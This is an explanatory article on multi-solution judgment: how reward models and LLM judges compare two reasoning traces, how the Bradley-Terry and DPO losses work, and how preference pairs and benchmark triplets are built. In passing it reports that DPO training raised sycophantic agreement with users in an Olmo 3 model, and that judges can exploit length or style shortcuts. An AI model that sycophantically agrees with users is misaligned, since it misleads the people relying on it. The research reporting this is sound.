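# Multi-solution judgment: can reward models rank two reasoning traces for the same problem, and what does that mean for preference optimisation?

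## What does it mean to judge two solutions to the same problem?

Multi-solution judgment is the task of reading two worked solutions to the same problem and deciding which is better. Several common methods train language models on pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair labelled as better. A training set can hold hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and human labelling at that scale is slow and expensive. Developers therefore use other language models for much of the labelling, so the quality of the training data depends on how well those models judge.

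A simple arithmetic problem shows what judging two solutions involves. Maya buys six notebooks at £1.50 each and uses a £1 voucher. How much does she pay?

- Solution A: Six notebooks cost 6 × £1.50 = £9. The voucher takes off £1. Maya pays £8.
- Solution B: Six notebooks cost 6 × £1.50 = £8. Maya pays £8.

Both solutions reach the correct answer, £8, but B does so through two mistakes that cancel out. It gets six times £1.50 wrong (the correct product is £9) and leaves out the voucher. Someone who checked only the final answers would rate the two solutions as equal.

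B could also have been worse in other ways. It could have multiplied correctly but forgotten the voucher and given the wrong answer, £9. It could have copied A line by line but worked out 6 × £1.50 three times, making the solution longer without adding anything. Or it could have said that six notebooks "definitely" cost £8, with more confidence than its arithmetic justified. A judge may meet any of these faults and will sometimes have to weigh one against another, as when comparing a long correct solution with a short one that contains a harmless slip.

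A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes to get from a problem to an answer. The policy is the model being trained, which writes the traces and learns from judgments of them. A reward model scores or ranks another model's outputs. A judge is any reward model or general-purpose language model that compares or grades traces.

Usage varies somewhat between papers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use "reasoning trace" only for the text that a model generates before it stops thinking and begins its reply to the user. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), by contrast, presents a judge whose training data contain only the finished responses, with the intermediate thinking removed. Two judges can therefore both "compare solutions" but receive quite different text.

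### What makes one trace better

Zhang and colleagues classify the merits of a trace in two ways. They separate the trace as a whole from its individual steps, and effectiveness (sound progress towards the answer) from efficiency (no wasted effort). The wrong product in solution B is a failure of effectiveness in a single step. Leaving out the voucher is a failure of the whole trace, since no single line contains the omission. Repeating a multiplication is a local inefficiency, and reopening a finished argument is a larger-scale one.

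To separate these merits from the final answer, Zhang and colleagues compared only traces that had reached the correct one. On about 1,500 such pairs, two existing reward models that grade individual steps picked the trace preferred by DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model applying the four criteria, 46.3% and 62.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figures show only that the older models were measuring something other than these criteria, not that they were measuring it badly.

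The different merits seem to occur together to some extent. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on their correct-only pairs, so its training data included no wrong answers marked as wrong. They used it to choose among 16 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The policy's accuracy rose from 44.7% with a single attempt to 64.0%.

Other researchers define the comparison differently. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses 600 pairs in which both traces are right or both are wrong, so a preference has to come from the reasoning. *The Weakest Link* (2026) also pairs correct solutions, and has the judge assess clarity, rigour, the correctness of intermediate steps and completeness. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), the judge picks the trace that repeats itself less and flows more smoothly.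 These last two approaches could well produce different verdicts on Maya's problem. Solution A does better on the correctness of intermediate steps, but B is shorter, repeats nothing and reads smoothly enough. A seemingly minor instruction in the prompt can therefore determine which trace is marked as the good one in the training data.

It is also unclear how well judges can separate several criteria. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, grade traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (no hidden shortcuts), coherence, utility (each step contributes) and factuality (no invented facts). The first three grades were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. The high correlations could mean that faithful traces also tend to be coherent and useful, or that the judge based all three grades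 on one overall impression.

Whatever the criterion, a label is still somebody's judgment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data, unlike the answers in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Numbers, verdicts and step scores

Some reward models, usually called "discriminative" or "scalar", output a single number. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a score. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to Maya's, in which two traces work out the area of a sector of a circle and both arrive at π/4. The concise trace scores 5.86, while the other, which rambles and repeatedly stops to correct itself, scores −15.5. The model outputs only the scores,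 so the explanation that the second trace is redundant comes from the researchers.

Generative reward models give their verdict as part of the text they generate. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* reads a question and two responses, reasons at length, and then picks one. It cannot declare a tie. It was trained with a reward of +1 for picking the correct response and −1 otherwise, with no example reasoning to imitate. A person can read the judge's reasoning and look for where it went wrong, though generating that text takes more time and computation than producing one number.

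The two kinds overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes judges that first write a check of the solution and then turn the probability of the word "Yes" into a score.

Process reward models grade each step of a trace, while outcome reward models give the whole trace one score. Liu and colleagues explain that a step's grade can indicate either whether the step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. Developers often estimate this likelihood by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting the successes. A true but useless step scores well on the first measure but may not on the second.

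Ranking two traces by their step grades requires combining each trace's grades into one score, and the method of combining them can change which trace ranks higher. Suppose one trace has four steps graded 0.9 each and another has two steps graded 0.85 each. Taking the lowest grade favours the longer trace, 0.9 to 0.85, while multiplying the grades favours the shorter one, 0.72 to 0.66.

### Comparing two traces or grading each alone

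A pairwise judge compares both traces and picks one. A pointwise judge grades each trace separately, and the preference follows from the two grades. The difference matters partly because pairwise judging can take much more computation. Grading 32 candidate traces takes 32 readings, whereas comparing every pair takes 496 comparisons, although a knockout tournament finds a winner in 31. Scalar reward models learn from pairs but, as *PaTaRM* (2025) notes, score one response at a time after training.

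One weakness of pointwise grades is that they produce ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, grading responses from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. When shown both responses and asked which was better, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and its choices recovered real differences that the grades had missed.

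Forcing a choice can also make a judge report a difference that isn't there. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small and now dated models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When the models graded two responses separately, the grades differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yet both models picked winners in direct comparison, and often picked a different winner when asked again. A third study, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), compared the two formats on replies to hateful posts and found no significant difference in agreement. Together, the three studies suggest that direct comparison helps when the responses really differ but misleads otherwise, though none of them settles the matter for reasoning traces.

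### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models that output a number learn from pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two traces, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that A wins the comparison is about 82%. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%.

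Training adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r_chosen is the score of the trace labelled better and r_rejected is the score of the other trace. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.20 if A is labelled better and about 1.70 if B is. If B is labelled better, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

The preference probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 also give 82%, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to every score for a problem leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee quality, since the better of two dreadful traces can have one. It also isn't a probability of being correct. The two sector traces both have the right answer, but their scores of 5.86 and −15.5 are 21.36 points apart, which gives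 a chance of about one in two billion that the rambling one is preferred.

The model also assumes that one number can capture everything that matters about a trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this and transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) among the model's assumptions, and adds that real preferences often violate them. For example, a labeller might prefer A to B for its rigour, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its clarity. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, so a scalar reward model trained on such labels must rank at least one of the pairs wrongly.

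### Where the name comes from, and what it does not cover

The name "multi-solution judgment" (MJ) comes from *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge reasoning about images. MJ is one of its twelve tasks. It was included because methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on chosen and rejected outputs, need preference samples, and developers frequently use vision-language reward models to assess those samples. Testing whether these models can tell a good trace from a bad one is therefore also a way to test the training data they will help to make.

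Each MJ item is a triplet (Q, R, R′) of a question, a good trace and a worse trace. The worse trace contains an inserted error, some redundant material, or an error stated in confident language. These are close to the faults in Maya's problem, but Ruan and colleagues added words like "definitely" only to steps that were already wrong, so none of the pairs tests unearned confidence by itself. The format falls between pairwise and pointwise judging because the judge sees both traces but must give each a score. The judge passes an item only if it scores the good trace higher, so giving both traces a 9 counts as a failure.

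Multi-solution judgment existed as a task before it had that name. In work on text-only models, it is usually called pairwise comparison or preference evaluation. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) contains 5,211 triplets, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

Comparing two solutions is easy to confuse with several related tasks. One is finding the first wrong step, which needs only one trace and outputs a location, such as the multiplication in solution B. A judge can prefer solution A without being able to locate that error. A judge that does locate it must still weigh the error against the faults in the other trace.

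An answer checker, a program or model that compares a solution's final answer with a known correct one, ignores the steps, so it passes both of Maya's solutions. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging the steps is usually harder because it requires verifying many intermediate claims, and that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it reliably.

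"Multi-solution" also has an unrelated meaning. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen et al., 2025) uses "multi-solution tasks" for problems with several valid answers, all of which one model has to find. Asked for every subset of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} that adds up to 6, a model should return {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. The main measure is recall, the share of valid answers that the model finds. The task involves no comparison between traces, and a low score means that the model stopped searching too early.

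## How does a judgment become training data?

A judge's verdict becomes a training record containing a problem, a chosen trace and a rejected trace. Developers have a model write several traces for each problem and have a judge score or compare them. They then sort the traces into pairs, discard the pairs they don't trust and train the policy on the rest. Some repeat the process with traces from the newly trained policy.

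### From sampled traces to pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO with a recipe in which the model to be trained generates both traces in each pair. These traces contain the model's own mistakes, so training on the pairs targets those mistakes directly. Developers also use traces from other models, for variety or because a dataset already exists. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses so it begins closer to the text in the pairs.

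If a pool mixes traces from several models and most of the chosen ones come from one strong model, a learner can pick up that model's style and miss what makes the content better. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project on reward models for images and text, avoids this by having one randomly selected model write all the candidates for a given prompt. If all the candidates are good, the project adds noise to the image and generates some worse ones.

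The judging step in *FinTrace* (2026), which trains a model to use external tools for financial tasks, is fairly typical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads one trajectory from the policy and one reference trajectory, in random order because judges can favour a position, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. *FinTrace* keeps only the pairs that the reference trajectory wins. The judge can therefore remove a pair but can't make the policy's trajectory the preferred one, and the policy learns nothing from the cases where it did better than the reference.

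Discarding ties is easy to justify, since any label on a tied pair is noise. Near-ties are harder to decide on. A judge is more likely to misorder them, which puts mislabelled pairs into the training set, but they also contain the finer distinctions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues take a cautious approach. They have GPT-5.2 score the candidates once side by side and once separately, and they keep a pair only if both rounds put the two responses in the same order. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its first phase pairs the best problem-solving strategy with each alternative. Its second phase pairs traces that use the same strategy and favours pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15, so that the policy learns small improvements in individual steps. This makes sense only if the scores are precise enough for such a small gap to reflect a real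 difference in quality.

A pair can also cover less than a whole trace. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a checker marks each step of a web-browsing agent as a pass or a fail. The developers look for two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged. For example, one attempt sets a priority field to High, as the goal requires, and the other sets it to Low. The pair contains only that decision. Pairing the full trajectories would also penalise the correct steps in the failed attempt.

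DPO receives only the pairs built from a judge's scores, however the judge arrived at them, so scores of 9 and 2 produce the same record as scores of 9 and 8. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves a formal version of this and warns that the scoring rule that is best at picking a single answer need not make the best training pairs. In one experiment, the researchers used a weighting of two scores that they had chosen on a validation set for picking answers. They predicted that a policy trained on its pairs would come within 0.04 of one trained on a rival rule's pairs, but the prediction failed.

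### The DPO loss

DPO starts from an objective that earlier methods optimised with reinforcement learning. The policy π should earn a high reward r without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally a copy of the policy from before preference training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the problem, y is a trace, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

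π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It scales the reference policy's probability for each trace according to the reward. With β = 0.1, a trace whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains a factor of e, or about 2.7, in relative probability. Z(x) makes the probabilities for problem x add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible trace, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation.

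Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both traces answer the same problem, so their Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. This is why DPO needs two solutions to the same problem. If the good and bad solutions answered different problems, the terms would not cancel.

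What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π* gives the margin m and the loss:

m = β [log(π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

loss = −log σ(m)

The loss has the same form as the one used to train a scalar reward model, with β times each trace's log-ratio replacing its score.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen trace and −3 for the rejected trace. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to generate the chosen trace, and about a twentieth as likely to generate the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. At the start of training, when the two policies are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.693.

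The gradient for the next update is multiplied by β and by a weight, σ(−m), which is 0.378 here and was 0.5 at the start. Pairs the policy already separates by a wide margin therefore have little influence, and pairs it ranks incorrectly have more. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen trace and −6 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.5, even though the policy has become less likely to write the chosen trace. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that DPO often works more by making rejected traces less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. If so, selecting the rejected trace deserves at least as much care as selecting the chosen one.

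The original experiments covered sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good traces, on logical reasoning that a machine can check. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once under both methods, 25 only under DPO and 8 only under fine-tuning. DPO's clearer gains were in consistency and trace quality. With a 27-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the rate of verified-correct solutions by 4.6 percentage points over fine-tuning.

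### Two routes for AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preference labels. Developers can use these labels to train a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write traces that the reward model scores highly. They can also train the policy directly on the labelled pairs with DPO.

The reward-model route gives feedback on traces that the policy generates during training, including kinds of trace that nobody labelled. The policy may move towards traces that the reward model scores wrongly, which the KL penalty is partly meant to limit. This route also takes more computation than DPO, because the policy has to keep generating text as it learns. DPO is simpler, but its labels cover a fixed set of traces. That set becomes less representative of the policy's output as the policy changes, which is the main reason for repeating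 the cycle with fresh samples.

In Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, Anthropic had a language model compare responses using a list of written principles, and its preferences about harmlessness helped to train a reward model. In 2023, Google researchers found that AI labels and human labels gave similar results on tasks such as summarisation. DPO appeared the same year. In Meta's work on self-rewarding language models, from January 2024, the policy graded its own responses instead of relying on a separate judge, and Meta used the grades to build pairs for successive rounds of DPO. Later that year, iterative reasoning preference optimisation applied repeated rounds of training to worked solutions, pairing traces that reached the right answer with traces that did not.

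Both routes remained in use in 2025 and 2026. *FinTrace* uses its judged pairs directly for DPO, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use 929,000 pairs to train a reward model. They also repeat the cycle for the reward model, using each version to help clean the preference data that train the next. The two routes can also be combined, with a reward model trained on AI labels used to label new pairs for DPO.

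Some developers now combine several kinds of feedback. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

*Olmo 3* (2025) also describes making pairs without judging them. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers paired traces from a stronger and a weaker model, assuming that the stronger model's trace was better. The judge-based method used for earlier models needed a diverse pool of models to write the candidates, and too few open reasoning models were available. For the version that answers directly, the developers used both methods. They made 125,000 pairs by taking the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller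 Qwen3-0.6B, and another 125,000 by having GPT-4.1 judge responses from a pool of 23 models.

Lee and colleagues found that the strong-against-weak method can work for reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen trace and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The gains were similar to those from pairs written by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 and sorted by an answer checker. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's traces made it worse, so the benefit came from the contrast within each pair.

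But leaving out the judge may have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that the DPO stage more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone.

### Which traces to pair

Suppose a policy writes four traces for Maya's notebook problem, where the correct answer is £8, and a judge scores each one out of 10.

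| Trace | Answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| W: correct throughout | £8 | 9 |
| X: multiplies correctly but forgets the voucher | £9 | 5 |
| Y: makes two mistakes that cancel out | £8 | 4 |
| Z: multiplies wrongly and forgets the voucher | £7 | 1 |

Different pairing rules turn these four traces into quite different training sets. In the table below, the chosen trace comes first.

| Rule | Resulting pairs |
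|---|---|
| Best against worst | W–Z |
| Best against all others | W–X, W–Y, W–Z |
| Right answer against wrong answer | W–X, W–Z, Y–X, Y–Z |
| All pairs | W–X, W–Y, W–Z, X–Y, X–Z, Y–Z |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 2 | W–X, W–Y, W–Z, X–Z, Y–Z |

Pairing the best trace with the worst gives the clearest contrast but uses only two of the traces. Taking all pairs gives six records, but they are far from independent because badly misjudging one trace can affect three of them. The rule based on answers produces the pair Y–X, which teaches the policy to prefer a trace with two cancelling mistakes to one with a single omission, although the judge ranked them the other way round.

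To build *COIG-P*, a Chinese preference dataset of about a million pairs, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 92,784 queries and had 15 models answer each one. For each query, one judge model drawn at random from a pool of eight scored the responses. This spreads the judges' individual biases across the dataset, but no response is scored by a second judge. The researchers dropped responses that scored below 5, formed every possible pair from the rest and kept those with a gap of about 2 points or more. Fifteen responses can form 105 pairs, so about a tenth of the possible pairs survived.

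To choose the gap, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data filtered at different thresholds. Its score on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, rose until the threshold reached 2 and then gradually fell. A stricter threshold presumably removes more labelling errors, but it also leaves fewer pairs and fewer subtle ones. Three postgraduate students then checked 240 pairs and accepted 90.83% of them. Acceptance was lowest in mathematics, at 85%, but the sample was split evenly across six domains, so that figure is based on only 40 pairs.

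Training on the mathematics pairs alone raised the model's AlignBench mathematics score only from 4.65 to 4.78 out of 10 and lowered its overall score. Training only on pairs of story continuations raised the mathematics score to 5.74. This is one model on one benchmark, with GPT-4o as the grader, so the result could be a quirk. But it suggests that better scores after DPO are weak evidence that the labels on the mathematical traces were right.

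The pairing rule can also change with the difficulty of the problem. In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a phone, sampling ten traces for each action. They assessed the reasoning by information gain, which measures how much each stage of a trace raises the estimated probability of the correct action. If a stage raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.6, its gain is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A stage that lowers the probability has a negative gain.

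When a group contained both correct and incorrect traces, the researchers chose a correct trace with high information gain and rejected an incorrect one with low gain. When all ten traces were correct, they chose one in which every stage helped and rejected one that reached the right action through an unhelpful stage. When all ten were wrong, they used the dataset's annotated trace as the chosen one.

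| Groups that supplied pairs | Accuracy on AITZ | Accuracy on AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 65.93% | 72.15% |
| Mixed and all-correct | 66.98% | 72.61% |
| Mixed and all-wrong | 64.07% | 71.14% |
| All three | 65.96% | 70.04% |

On AITZ and AMEX, two datasets of phone tasks, adding pairs from the all-correct groups to the mixed ones improved results by 1.05 and 0.46 percentage points. These gains are small, but they are some evidence that comparing the reasoning of two successful traces is worthwhile. Adding the all-wrong groups hurt results on both datasets, which the researchers attribute to the annotated traces being too unlike the agent's own. Information gain requires a known correct action, so the method would not carry over directly to problems without one.

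Lee and colleagues tested more directly how much the final answer matters. They built pairs of traces from the same 3,500 mathematics problems in every combination of right and wrong answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one worked best, raising accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Pairing two wrong answers worked least well, but accuracy still rose to 71.9%. The answers clearly matter, but most of the improvement seems to come from other differences between the traces.

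Choosing pairs by the quality of their reasoning also reduced the amount of training data needed. A judge rated each trace on five qualities, such as factuality and whether each step follows from the last, and the researchers selected the pairs with the largest gaps in ratings. With 5,000 of these pairs, accuracy on hard mathematics problems came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Large gaps in how well the steps followed from one another were the most consistently useful.

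### Which pairs to judge in the first place

All of these rules except the strong-against-weak method need scores or verdicts before they can form pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, consider how to choose pairs before any are labelled. If labels cost more than traces, a developer can generate a large pool of traces and have only the most informative pairs judged.

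They measure a selection of pairs by its shortfall, meaning how far the DPO-trained policy ends up below the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective. Their main theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on the shortfall, and both have the same form:

constant × (1/n) × tr(I Σ⁺)

The number of labelled pairs is n. The matrix I measures how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to changes in each direction of its parameters. Σ measures how much information the selected pairs provide about each direction, Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The upper bound holds for DPO with high probability once n is large enough. The lower bound is an average over possible optimal policies and applies to any method of learning from the same labels, so another training algorithm could improve on DPO by at most a constant factor.

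As a simplified example of the formula, suppose that only two independent directions matter, with importance 4 and 1. If the pairs reveal equal amounts about both, the trace is 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. If two-thirds of the information concerns the more important direction, the trace falls to 4/(2/3) + 1/(1/3) = 9, about the same reduction as collecting 11% more labels. If all the information concerned one direction, the other would remain unknown however many pairs the judge read.

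The ideal selection depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues prove that a developer can use the reference policy instead and lose at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the policies are. In their simulations, this substitute did almost as well as the ideal selection. Favouring traces with high probability under the reference policy did poorly.

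The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that the selected pairs cover every direction that comparisons can reveal. The researchers acknowledge that large neural networks may meet these conditions only approximately. Their language-model tests used film reviews and general dialogue, with two small, old models, GPT-2-large and Pythia-2.8B. The selected pairs beat arbitrary ones in both settings, but neither setting involved reasoning traces. The theorem doesn't rank the rules in the table above, because it concerns which pairs to label before anyone knows which trace is better. It is probably most useful when people provide the labels, although a long reasoning trace can be expensive for a model to judge too.

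### When an answer checker can replace the judge

Developers don't need a judge when an answer checker can compare a trace's final answer with a known one, and a right answer is good enough evidence of a good trace. The checker sorts the traces into right and wrong, and each preference pair then consists of a right trace preferred over a wrong one. Developers can also skip the pairs and use the checker's result as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in the final stage of Olmo 3. If a machine can verify every step, as in some formal proofs, they also don't need a judge to establish that the reasoning is valid.

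Pairing a correct trace with an incorrect one requires a problem that the policy solves only some of the time. If each trace is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then k traces include both kinds with probability 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. For four traces, this is 88% when p is 0.5 but only 34% when p is 0.9. Sampling 16 traces when p is 0.9 raises the probability to 81% but takes four times the compute. As a policy improves, more of its problems produce only correct traces, which a checker cannot rank.

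A judge can compare two traces that both reach the correct answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on complex reasoning. They started from 64,000 prompts, with four traces per prompt from each model. A known answer can also help the judge directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give GPT-5.2 the reference answer when it scores responses.

A checker that looks only at final answers also passes traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Y. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Med-REFL* that this is a particular problem in medicine. Calculators can check steps in mathematics and compilers can locate errors in code, but checking a step in a diagnosis usually takes an expert or a search through medical literature. Models trained only on final answers can then learn the flawed reasoning.

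One method estimates the quality of each reasoning step from many final answers. A model explores a tree of possible traces for a multiple-choice question, and each step's value is the number of correct paths through it minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. If eight of ten paths end correctly, the value is 0.6. These values helped to produce 33,000 pairs for DPO, and training on them raised the average accuracy of Huatuo-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, from 50.78% to 54.37% across seven benchmarks. The method still relies on a language model's judgment to find the first mistake among the low-valued steps. It would also give a high value to a faulty step that usually leads to the right option.

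Even this approach needs an answer key. Tasks such as writing a treatment plan, an informal proof or policy advice often have no single answer to compare with, so automatic labelling depends on a judge or on an assumption about which model writes better traces.

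## How are same-question triplets built?

A same-question triplet consists of one problem, a better reasoning trace and a worse one. It looks like a DPO training pair, but its builder has to establish which trace is better without using the judge being tested. Some researchers take a good trace and deliberately make it worse. Others collect several attempts at a problem and sort them using an answer key or human reviewers. Both methods tend to leave differences unrelated to quality, such as length or authorship, and a judge can sometimes use these to pick the better trace without following the reasoning.

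### Editing a good trace

Ruan and colleagues built the VLRMBench triplets by editing. They began with 16,550 questions about images, drawn from four mathematics datasets, two datasets on visual hallucination (describing things that are not in the image) and two that involve several images. Qwen2VL-7B, a small vision-language model, tried each question with and without the image. They kept the 6,715 questions it got wrong both times, because a question it could answer without the image didn't depend on the image, and one it could answer with the image was too easy.

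A larger model, QVQ-72B-preview, then wrote a reasoning trace for each question. After the researchers discarded traces with wrong answers and had GPT-4o divide the rest into steps, 3,335 traces remained. They dropped traces with fewer than 5 or more than 20 steps and adjusted the mix of question types. Three PhD volunteers reviewed the traces, and whenever one found an error, all three reviewed and corrected that trace together. The final 1,000 traces comprise 547 on mathematics, 396 on hallucination and 57 on multiple images.

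Each triplet contains a good trace, R, and a worse trace, R′, which is a copy of R with one of three kinds of edit. The examples below are invented. Suppose a question shows a bar chart of a bakery's sales and asks how many more loaves it sold on Monday than on Tuesday. R has three steps: Monday's bar reaches 40, Tuesday's bar reaches 25, and the difference is 40 − 25 = 15.

| Edit | Invented example of the change |
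|---|---|
| Inserted error | Step 2 becomes "Tuesday's bar reaches 20." |
| Inserted redundancy | Step 3 becomes "Monday's bar, as the chart shows, reaches 40. The difference is 40 − 25 = 15." |
| Error in confident words | Step 2 becomes "Tuesday's bar definitely reaches 20." |

GPT-4o inserted errors into some steps of each trace, but never all. To make the redundant versions, the researchers repeated material from an earlier step in a later one and had GPT-4 paraphrase it. The confident versions reuse the traces with inserted errors. The three kinds of edit produced 998, 997 and 994 traces, from which the researchers formed 2,986 triplets. Most questions therefore appear three times, twice with essentially the same error, so the triplets provide less independent evidence than 2,986 triplets from different questions would.

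The redundant traces keep the right answer, so in about a third of the triplets "better" means more concise. A judge that checks only for mistakes has no basis for preferring R there, and marking it wrong penalises it for using a different criterion. Always choosing the shorter trace would get nearly all of these triplets right.

A change of style could also reveal the edit, because QVQ wrote R, while R′ mixes QVQ's text with insertions by another model. The judge can compare the two texts to find the steps that changed and ignore the rest. In the bakery example, the judge might not need the chart, because "reaches 20" contradicts the "40 − 25" in the next step.

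Because everything else is the same, a judge's preference for R must come from the edit or the order of the traces. Ruan and colleagues offset the effect of order by showing each pair in both orders and adding up the scores. But these pairs don't look much like those from a training run, where a policy usually writes its traces separately and may solve the problem in two quite different ways.

### Hiding the edit

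Some researchers try to make inserted errors harder to spot. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Pro insert a wrong answer midway through a trace and carry it through to the conclusion. A filter removes edited traces that differ in length from the original by more than 15%, contain giveaway words such as "incorrect", or still end with the right answer.

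On questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, 96.6% of the edited traces were within the length limit, compared with 68.2% on competition mathematics and 54.6% on graduate-level science. Gemini sometimes had to restructure a long derivation to carry the error through. Filtering on length therefore controls for length as a shortcut, but it probably favours arguments that are easy to edit.

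Carrying the error through also removes contradictions, but it makes the final answer wrong, so a judge can succeed by solving the problem and comparing answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) prevents this by keeping the right answer. It takes easy visual questions that several models consistently answer correctly and inserts one type of flaw into the reasoning, such as a misread image, a circular argument or a unit error, so the judge has to examine the steps. However, a trace with a serious mistake has to correct for it somewhere to reach the right answer, and that step may look odd.

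*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) includes an edit that deletes the last quarter of a solution and puts the correct answer back at the end. The join is obvious, but no language model writes new text, so there is no second author's style to detect. This is a good test of whether a judge reads the steps at all, though few real traces would break off like that.

### Several flawed traces around one reference

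In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of edits to train a reward model for reasoning. They took 3,000 primary-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 3,000 programming problems. They removed the final answer or code from each reference solution, leaving only the reasoning, and had a language model write several flawed versions of it.

Each flawed version has one of seven types of fault, which for mathematics are arithmetic slips, wrong operations, mixed-up units, omitted cases, unsupported jumps, stopping too early and empty filler. For the mathematical edits, the model is instructed to keep most of the wording, update later calculations to match the error and never hint that anything is wrong. After dropping problems with fewer than four usable flawed traces, the researchers had 2,989 mathematics groups with 18,764 flawed traces, or about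 six for each reference.

The traces in a group address the same problem but differ in their faults, so a reward model can't do well by learning to spot only one kind of mistake. This reward model also scores each trace separately, so it can't find an altered step by comparing two versions, as a judge can with the VLRMBench triplets.

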